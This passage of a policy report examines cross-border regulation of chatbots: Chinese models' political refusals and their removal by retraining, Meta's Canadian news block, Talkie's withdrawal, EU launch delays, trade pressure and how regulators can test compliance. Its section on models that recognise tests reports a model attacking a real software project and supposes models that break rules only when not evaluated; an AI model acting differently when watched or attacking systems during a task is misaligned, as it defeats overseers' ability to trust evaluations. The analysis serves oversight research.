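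The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help in organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed or researched a view. They often refused to help organise people even in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that opposed the government but involved no organising. When asked to classify requests, three of the four models could nearly always tell such criticism from attempts to mobilise people, so an inability to distinguish them does not explain the refusals. As with filters, developers may prefer blocking too much to risking a penalty.

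Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from software on the companies' servers. Their findings therefore support those of *R1dacted* on what Chinese models restrict, but not on whether the restrictions remain when the models run on other servers.

### Did regulation cause the refusals?

Liu and colleagues say that their study cannot answer this question. Chinese and American models differ in regulation, training data, design and developers' choices, and comparing the models cannot separate the effects of these differences. Changing only the place names shows that a model treats China differently, but not why.

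Training data could also explain why Chinese models avoid certain subjects. Decades of censorship have removed those subjects from the Chinese internet, and a model trained on what remains may avoid them even if no one ordered its developer to censor them. There is some evidence for this in American models, which also refused more requests about China than about other places. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

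To narrow down the explanations, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8%. If training data were the main cause, a model's answers in Chinese and in English should differ greatly, but they differed much less than the answers of Chinese and American models did. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality or market demand is an unlikely explanation.

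ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the 10% refusal rate, was a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. The other three Chinese models were released later and refused at least 32% of the time. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but only one model predates the rules, and its academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the refusals either. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, because the rules prohibit this kind of content and the CAC tests for it, but nobody has measured how much of the refusal rate it explains.

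### Omissions and differences between languages

Refusals are the easiest restriction to count. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) also looked for omissions. They analysed 156,486 answers in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models had mentioned.

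DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked to describe a Chinese figure. Baidu's model rarely refused these requests but often left things out. Counting only refusals would therefore make Baidu's model look much more open than it was. But the evidence on omissions is thin. Only nine of the 57 people born in China had an accusation of a crime that enough models agreed on, most of the models were Western, and Baidu's gave shorter answers in general. The practice is not unique to Chinese models. Russian models refused most often about Russians, and Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

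Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions in Chinese and English about Taiwan's status. A model passed only if all its answers in both languages acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's standard phrases. All six Chinese models failed, and DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages. But nine of the eleven Western models failed too, some by a single answer. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring himself, so the test measures agreement with a contested political position as well as openness.

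Qwen3 Max returned an error message instead of an answer to some questions, which Ko attributes to a filter on the server. He reached the model through an international intermediary, so such a filter can affect people abroad who use the company's servers.

DeepSeek's chat model got five answers right in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that the company may have tuned its English answers for foreign propaganda, though he calls this speculative. This four-question difference just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance in Ko's test, but an exact version of the test, which is better suited to such a small sample, gives a probability of about 0.13 that chance alone would produce such a gap.

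A larger evaluation found the opposite pattern in another Chinese model. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A developer can therefore publish one set of weights that is much more restricted in the language of its home market than in others. Most foreigners avoid the heavier restrictions, but Chinese speakers in countries such as Malaysia or Canada do not. The US congressman Khanna (2026) complained in an August letter that the government no longer publishes its results on content manipulation by Chinese models, so fewer such figures may appear in future.

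### Removing the restrictions

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to Perplexity's version, they found none of the stock answers or refusals they had seen in the original.

A company can also use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on a test by CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models. CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The original answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that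 there was. The test covered only one pair of models, and CTGT has a commercial interest in the result.

Six smaller models that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 also showed little censorship, censoring at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. The experiment with 30 answers about Taiwan suggests that a restriction passes to a new model if the training examples include it. Examples chosen to teach mathematics or finance may include very little about Chinese politics, which could explain the low rates.

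Colville and colleagues are less optimistic. They tested models from ten companies, including some that developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official "guidance", which includes the favourable selection of facts as well as censorship. They say that developers struggled to remove it, and that versions of DeepSeek's model that no longer refused questions still gave slanted answers. Their study is qualitative, so it has no rates to compare with those of the other researchers. But the findings are compatible, because a model can stop refusing questions and still describe China the way the Chinese government wants.

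Retraining also requires someone to notice the problem and pay to fix it. A company that wants a cheap model for customer service has little reason to check what it says about Tiananmen Square, so the restriction will probably remain in many products even though most of it is technically easy to remove.

Developers could avoid exporting the restrictions by keeping a separate version for China, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. The evidence for chatbots is indirect. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compared how 19 models described 3,991 public figures. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was relatively favourable to figures associated with support for China and Russia, and Alibaba's to those associated with support for the United States and Europe. They infer that Baidu builds for the home market while Alibaba has international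 ambitions. But this difference is between two companies, and all the queries came from Belgium, so the study could not detect whether a company serves one version in China and another abroad. Colville and colleagues report that most of the models China promotes through government partnerships are either filed with the CAC or fine-tuned from models that are.

### Why China is a special case

The Chinese rules have probably changed what people outside China read, which few governments have achieved with a rule about how models behave. But market access explains only part of this, because the developers are based in China and cannot leave it as easily as they could leave a foreign market. The state also has influence through investment. According to Colville and colleagues, state bodies have invested in Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and state-owned enterprises hold significant stakes in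 key subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance.

Brazil could copy China's filing requirement and keyword list, but a developer in California could refuse to file and lose only its Brazilian users. A foreign developer that complied would have no reason to publish the Brazilian version of its model as the main one, so Brazil would also be unlikely to influence users elsewhere through published weights.

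China does use market access as leverage over foreign developers, and most have ended up outside its market. According to Pan and Xu, it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, months before the Interim Measures existed. A foreign company that sells other products in China can work with a local developer instead. Apple needed local partners for the AI features on its Chinese iPhones, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had chosen his company. Under this kind of arrangement, a Chinese model gives the answers in China, so the change is geo-fenced and the foreign company does not have to alter its own model.

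## Withdrawal, withheld features and pressure from the developer's home government

A company that objects to a country's rule rarely has to leave the whole market, because it can often remove only the feature the rule covers. The profit at stake (R in the decision model) is then only what that feature earns, so even a modest compliance cost can make refusal the better choice for the company. The country loses the feature, and whether that matters depends on what it wanted from the rule.

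### News on Facebook and Google in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires Meta and Google to pay Canadian news outlets for their content. Meta called the law's premise "fundamentally flawed" and said it could reasonably comply only by no longer offering news in Canada. In August 2023 it stopped Canadian users from seeing or sharing news on Facebook and Instagram. Google kept news available and negotiated an exemption in return for C$100 million a year. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), that deal lasts five years and expires in 2029.

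Google probably had much more to lose than Meta from removing news. A Facebook feed without news articles still has posts from friends, groups and advertisers, but people use a search engine partly to find news. Google also agreed to pay less than the government had estimated in September 2023, when it calculated that its formula would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

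Meta seems to have lost little from the block. Parker, Park and colleagues (2024), in *When journalism is turned off*, collected posts from June to December 2023 in 589 political and local Facebook groups that had often shared Canadian news. The number of posts and the average reactions to them did not change after the block. In a sample of 60 groups, about as many people were posting as before. Members of political groups posted screenshots of articles instead of links, and the screenshots attracted as much total engagement as the links had. The study only compares activity before and after the block, and it did not measure Meta's advertising income or the habits of people outside these groups. But if news had been important to Facebook's business, activity in these groups should have declined.

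The publishers lost much more. Engagement fell by about 64% on national outlets' Facebook pages and by about 85% on local outlets' pages. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, a year after the block, Canadian outlets had lost 43% of their engagement across all social media, because gains on other platforms did not make up for the loss. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 no longer were.

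Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The News Canadians Actually See*, found that engagement fell by 89% in rural areas and 48% in large cities in the six months after Meta's block, but the block was not the only cause. Several owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the time. News organisations also cut their posts on X by 55% between January 2023 and December 2025, although X had not blocked them.

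Most Canadian users did not know about the change, which limited the public pressure on Meta to reverse it. In the survey by Lavigne and colleagues, only 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there. Of those who knew, 45% said they had started visiting news websites directly, whereas the 2024 study had found no sign that Canadians were looking for news elsewhere. Both findings could be right, since the people who knew were a minority and may have overstated how much they had adapted.

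Canada wanted money for journalism and got C$100 million a year from Google but nothing from Meta. Publishers also lost many of their readers on Meta's platforms. Despite Meta's block on news, 36% of its Canadian users still reported seeing news or links to news on Facebook or Instagram in 2024, which arguably brings the company back within the scope of Canada's law. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog that strongly supports the law, complained in November 2026 that Canada's broadcasting regulator had left a legal challenge to Meta's conduct unresolved for 290 days.

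### Talkie in Australia and the UK

Talkie, owned by the Shanghai company MiniMax, is a companion service where users chat and role-play with AI characters. Anyone can create a character, according to eSafety, the Australian regulator. On 24 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which worked with Australia's ABC News, reported that Talkie's characters had sent degrading and sexualised messages to children. Apple had already removed the app from its store worldwide, a day after the Bureau approached it with the evidence (KBY Technologies, *Apple Pulls Talkie AI App*, 2026). Days later, Talkie blocked people in Australia and the UK from using its website (Cedar News, *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation*, 2026).

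MiniMax did not answer the journalists' questions. The reports mention no order from either government, but both were preparing rules. Australia's lower house had extended a bill on online safety to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, reports planned fines of up to A$100 million. Britain proposed to bar under-18s from services that primarily offer sexual relationships. But the Bureau is British and the ABC is Australian, so MiniMax may have left the two countries because the publicity was worst there.

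The model can explain this kind of withdrawal even without an order to leave. One research firm estimated that Talkie had almost 11 million monthly users worldwide in October, and Australia and the UK probably accounted for a small share of them. To comply, Talkie would have needed reliable age checks and some control over an enormous number of characters, so even a modest expected fine could have made leaving cheaper.

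This withdrawal was a partial success for a government that wanted to protect children. The website became unavailable, but the app was still on Google Play on 26 November, and copies already installed on iPhones kept working. Children can also move to another companion service, perhaps one that journalists watch less closely, and the withdrawal took the service away from adults too.

The withdrawal did not protect children in other countries. Apple's decision affected more countries. Faisal reports that the app disappeared from all 51 national stores where it had been available. The removal may not last, because Apple also removed Talkie in 2024 and MiniMax released a new version the following year. China has banned virtual partners for its own under-18s since July 2026, but Chinese companies can still offer them to children abroad.

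Canada and Talkie suggest that whether a withdrawal serves a government's aims depends on what it wanted from the company. The company's departure mostly works if the government wants to stop its residents from receiving something harmful, but defeats the purpose if it wants the company to provide something, such as payments to publishers or accurate answers about elections. A government that bans chatbots from insulting the president, and cares only about the insults, can therefore accept withdrawal. Its citizens may disagree, because they lose everything else the chatbot did.

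### AI features that reached Europe late

Developers have more often delayed products in the EU than withdrawn them. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Product | Released elsewhere | Reached the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 | Talks with regulators |
| Meta AI | September 2023, in the US | March 2025, text only | It could not train on Europeans' posts |
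| Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |

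The evidence that regulation caused the delay is strongest for Bard, because the regulator confirmed it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in June 2023 that Google had not yet supplied the privacy assessment it needed. When Bard arrived a month later, the commission said Google had made changes to transparency and user controls. The EU waited about two months for Bard and got these changes in return.

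From October 2024, Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac, in American English, but not on an iPhone. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, covered Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. Translation work and data protection law would have affected both devices, so the Act very probably caused the difference.

The law may not have made the delay necessary. Apple said the act's duty to let rival products work with its own could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, saw the delay as an admission that Apple's AI features would restrict competition. Withholding a popular feature also puts political pressure on a regulator, whatever the engineering problems. Apple released most of the features in the EU five months after their American launch. The act had not changed, although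 the European Commission had by then specified some of Apple's duties in more detail.

The other delays are harder to attribute. Sora was also unavailable in the UK and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. OpenAI may have been cautious there because both countries' data protection laws resemble the GDPR. But demand was so high on the day Sora launched that OpenAI had to suspend new registrations, and a shortage of computing power would also be a reason to delay release in some countries.

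Meta excluded the EU when it released these Llama models but planned to include the UK, whose data protection law is nearly the same. This suggests that Meta was worried more about how EU authorities would apply the law than about its content. The licence still let Europeans use products that others had built on the models, so it mostly restricted European developers. Meta excluded the EU again for Llama 4 in April 2025.

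Data protection and competition law are much more likely causes of such delays than the AI Act, which critics of European regulation often blame. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after most of these products had launched, though companies may have been anticipating it. Most of the waits lasted two to five months. Meta AI's lasted a year and a half, partly because of the training pause that Ireland's regulator had requested.

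Delay is a cheaper way to refuse a rule than permanent withdrawal. The developer loses a few months of income from the market but gains time to make compliance cheaper, learn how strictly the regulator will apply the rule and lobby for a softer one.

### Tariffs, sanctions and trade talks

A developer can also ask its own government to oppose the foreign rule. In the decision model, this mainly lowers q, the chance that refusing to comply leads to a block, because a foreign government that fears tariffs has a reason not to enforce its law.

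On 21 February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs in response to digital services taxes, which fall mostly on large American platforms. He also directed them to examine whether EU or UK rules led American companies to develop or use their products in ways that undermined free speech, a description that could cover many behavioural requirements for chatbots.

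On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. The threat was specific, and Canada sells most of its exports to the United States.

Brazil resisted for longer. In July 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50% and sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had suspended X. The tariff order cited both Brazilian court orders to American platforms and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so the dispute was only partly about technology. Brazil's courts convicted Bolsonaro that September. In January 2026 the country's competition authority ordered Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, which suggests that the tariffs had not deterred Brazilian regulators from acting against American companies.

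The EU also continued to enforce its rules, fining X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. Later that month the United States imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, and on four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The bans came too late to prevent the fine, but because they targeted individuals, they may influence the next official who has to decide a case.

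Canada's news law may be the next to change. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told journalists in November 2026 that the return of news to Facebook and Instagram would "very likely" come through trade talks with the United States. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) interprets her decision to tell journalists as a pressure tactic.

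Two weeks later, Politico reported that Canada and Meta had been close to a deal before the trade talks collapsed in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would restore news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and pay for two positions at the body that distributes Google's money, in exchange for an exemption from the act. The report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it.

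According to MediaPolicy.ca, the exemption would not require Meta to pay publishers anything under the act. The commercial deals would probably cover the use of news in Meta's AI products, and Meta could choose which publishers to deal with. The Canadian trade union Unifor objected to the reported exemption on 2 December in a letter to Miller, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026).

If Canada accepts such terms, Meta will have gained more from three years of withdrawal than Google did from complying. That would encourage other companies to refuse similar laws. It would also be hard to tell how much the withdrawal contributed, because American trade pressure gives the Canadian government a reason to settle, as do publishers who want their Facebook readers back.

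### Why the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025, after a year of American complaints about European technology rules.

The case for American influence rests mainly on timing. In February 2025 US vice-president JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI and criticised European rules on American companies. In July the European Commission insisted that there would be no pause in its AI rules. In August Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American technology, and in November the Commission proposed a pause.

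European companies were asking for the same thing. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the act. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that regulation was holding back European technology firms. The European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance, so the duties would have started before there was an agreed way to meet them.

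The choice of which duties to delay fits the European explanation better. The American government complained most about digital taxes, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the omnibus on AI left all of these in place. It also did not postpone the existing duties on developers of general-purpose models, the biggest of whom are American. If American pressure had shaped the omnibus, it would probably have eased these rules first. The duties it did postpone affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers.

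American pressure may still have made the delay easier for the Commission to propose, since the delay could reduce tension with Washington while helping European industry. But the late standards and the demands from European companies would probably have been enough to cause the delay without that pressure. The delay is therefore poor evidence that a home government can make the EU abandon a rule it wants to keep.

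### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A developer's home government is often also its customer. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to add "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, refusing to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

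Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to change the terms in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an enemy sabotage military equipment. It had also threatened to make the company drop its limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

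The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. When the formal letter arrived in March, Anthropic said the designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while the case over that designation continued.

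Anthropic already made a version of Claude for national security customers that refused fewer requests involving classified material. It could have built another exception for one customer, so engineering costs do not explain its refusal. The contract was also small next to the company's revenue, which it had put at an annual rate of $14 billion earlier in February. The larger risk in refusing was that military contractors would stop buying Claude for their other work. Anthropic had to weigh that risk against its stated principles, its employees and the likelihood that giving in would bring further demands.

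The department could carry out its threat because it had other suppliers. On the day of Hegseth's designation, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict as Anthropic's. If OpenAI's account is right, the dispute was partly about whether the company or the government should decide what the limits meant in practice.

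A foreign government that stops buying a model has the same advantage if a competitor can replace the model, but it usually has fewer contractors to bring into the dispute and no equivalent of the Defense Production Act that it can use against a company based abroad. Even with those powers, the Defense Department did not get Anthropic to drop its two exceptions before the deadline.

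## Checking and enforcing a behavioural requirement from inside one country

When X withheld a post in Brazil, anyone there could open the link and see from the notice that the company had obeyed for that post. A rule about a chatbot's answers is much harder to check, because the same question can get different answers on different days. The developer can also replace the model or adjust the filter at any time without renaming the product, so a test result may be out of date within weeks. And a ban on a kind of answer has to hold however the user asks for it.

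### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a regulator sends a chatbot 300 different test prompts and gets no forbidden answers. If the tests are independent, a chatbot that breaks the rule in 1% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of producing this result. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the violation rate is no higher than about 1%. If users send a million requests of the same kind a day, that could mean 10,000 forbidden answers a day.

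Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit, which makes it easy to see how large a test has to be:

| Test prompts, none with a forbidden answer | Highest violation rate still plausible | Forbidden answers a day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Sending 300,000 prompts is easy, but someone has to judge the answers. A person reading one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours. Software is faster, but if it wrongly flagged one in every 200 lawful answers, staff would still have about 1,500 answers to recheck.

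The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In the earlier example of a ban on insulting the president, a filter let through 50 insults among a million messages a day. A random sample of 300 messages would have only a 1.5% chance of including one. A regulator would do better to write prompts designed to produce insults. The filter missed 5% of insults, so 300 such prompts might produce about 15. But the result would then apply only to the regulator's prompts, which may be easier or harder to block than what real users write. Sending 30 prompts ten times each is less informative than sending 300 different ones, because a filter that recognises a phrase once will usually recognise it again.

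Testing a chatbot with a set of prompts cannot confirm that it never breaks a rule. A regulator could instead set a maximum rate of rule violations on an agreed type of test and repeat the test after each major update. It would have to keep some of the prompts secret, or the developer could adjust the chatbot's filter to handle only the prompts in the test.

### What outsiders can check

Some requirements need no statistics, while others leave almost no trace in the product:

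| Requirement | What a regulator can check from outside | What it needs the company to show |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent warning | Whether the warning appears | Nothing |
| Refusing certain requests | How often test prompts get round the ban | How often real users do |
| An age limit | Whether a tester can sign up as a child | How many real children get through |
| Careful choice of training data | Almost nothing | Records of the data and how the company filtered it |
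| Reporting dangerous users to the police | The published policy | Flagged conversations and the decisions about them |
| Safeguards against help with weapons | Whether some known tricks work | Results of expert tests, and records of attempted misuse |

Journalists needed only free accounts to find gaps in Grok's restrictions. But a tester has to appear to be a local user, or the provider may serve another country's version. Running the same prompts from abroad then shows whether the developer changed the model's behaviour only in that country or worldwide.

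Procedures for reporting users are much harder to test this way. A tester working for the regulator could pretend to plan a shooting, but if the procedure worked, the police might come to the tester's home. If nothing happened, the regulator wouldn't know whether the software had missed the conversation or an employee had read it and decided it was harmless. A sample of real cases would answer this, but British Columbia could not get even one user's chat history from OpenAI. DeepSeek's undertaking to filter its training data is just as hard to check from outside.

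### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and that assumption has become less safe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on Astra's abilities and safety tests, which found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement might carry over to ordinary use, or might partly disappear when nothing looks like a test.

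A clean test result may give a regulator less evidence of compliance than the number of prompts suggests, because the model may recognise some of them as tests. As an invented example, suppose a regulator sends 300 prompts to a model that breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary conversations. The model recognises 80% of the prompts as tests and never breaks the rule when it does. Only the other 60 prompts can reveal a violation, so the model has about a 30% chance of passing. If it recognised none of the prompts, the chance would be about 0.2%. Sending more prompts of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

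Models recognising that they are being tested is probably a smaller problem for rules on speech than for rules on dangerous actions. A short question about a president looks like something any user might ask, whereas testing whether an AI agent will attack a computer network usually requires an elaborate artificial setting. A model may also mention a test without behaving differently because of it, or recognise a test without mentioning it.

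Real conversations would be better evidence than tests, because they show how the model answers when it is not being tested. A regulator could compare the violation rate in a random sample of them with the rate in its own tests. But only the provider has them, and handing them over would expose users' private messages unless someone first removed identifying details.

### Who has the power to inspect

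Few governments can demand this kind of access. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules, guidance and bills from places that host no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. Their twenty jurisdictions include Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and the EU itself. Up to 30 July 2026, they found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, so it is not consistent about Korea.)

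Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for companies to assess themselves, and 30 allow or require assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Most of the provisions also name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure. Only two documents, one from the EU and one from the UK, provide for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for help with weapons. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the survey, 27 specify no way of detecting a violation.

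Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute does some of the most advanced testing, including attempts to get round safeguards. But it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot order a company to change one. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires checks before release and again after a major model update, but only from companies that sell to the state. The Japanese government's influence may extend beyond its formal powers, because a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

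The survey probably understates what governments can do, because it leaves out defence, national security, and general laws that do not single out this kind of AI. Italy's data protection authority used one such law, the GDPR, to suspend ChatGPT. But the survey records what a body is formally allowed to do, not whether it has the staff or expertise to do it. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps make the EU's powers look complete.

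### The EU's two sets of powers over ChatGPT

The EU can examine OpenAI under two laws, one aimed at the model and the other at the product:

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk" | ChatGPT's search function, since 31 August 2026 |
| What the company must do | Test the riskiest models, including by trying to make them misbehave | Assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, users' well-being and other interests |
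| Who checks | Mainly the company, with the AI Office able to investigate | Independent auditors, researchers with access to data, and the European Commission |
| Main gap | No compulsory outside evaluator | Answers that do not use search may not count |

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act grant the strongest inspection powers in the survey. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough, and request measures up to taking the model off the market. It can also fine the company.

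However, these powers poorly suit many behavioural requirements. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the code of practice that explains the term lists dangers such as major accidents, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A chatbot's wrong advice about unemployment benefits is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The code is the most detailed guide to how a company should test its models, but according to Schwab and colleagues it binds only the companies that signed it.

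The Digital Services Act applies more directly to what a chatbot says. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content and negative effects on elections or on users' mental health. An independent auditor must then examine how OpenAI does this. The act does not specify which answers ChatGPT must give, so the auditor will judge OpenAI's handling of risks more than individual answers.

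The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which may limit how much of the product auditors can examine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only part of its audience. A teenager who asks ChatGPT for advice without triggering a web search might therefore fall outside the new duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

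The Commission, the most powerful inspector in the survey, exercises both sets of powers on behalf of the whole bloc, so no single country can use them alone. If Estonia worried about what ChatGPT told voters before an Estonian election, it would have to persuade the Commission to investigate.

### Florida's request and the American auditors

Florida is trying to control how OpenAI develops its models. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from his office, accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

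On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate it is. In the motion, Uthmeier also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to features that prolong conversations. He argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for such limits themselves.

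Florida could check some of this with a few ordinary accounts. A tester can try to sign up as a 14-year-old or count how often the chatbot writes "I". But nobody can tell from the product whether OpenAI has begun training its next model, or how well it has tested that model. The lawsuit may help, because American courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents.

Scribner (2026) points out in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that if Florida wins, OpenAI could change ChatGPT nationwide, use location to tailor it for Florida, or stop offering some services there. OpenAI could apply age limits and changes to the chatbot's manner only in Florida, but it couldn't confine a ban on development to the state, because it cannot train a model everywhere except in Florida. A development ban would therefore affect everyone, as the prohibition of the General Electric and Honeywell merger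 did.

Its breadth may also make it harder to win. Scribner notes that companies can challenge state restrictions in court and that federal law may override some of them. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) presents the case as a test of how far states can go while the federal government declines to set limits. By early December, news reports had not mentioned a ruling. Because OpenAI is an American company, a victory for Florida would be weak evidence of what Brazil or Canada could achieve.

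The federal government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. An executive order in June 2026 sought a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The task force that followed told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

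*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December on a deadline of 31 December for each to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later. The auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

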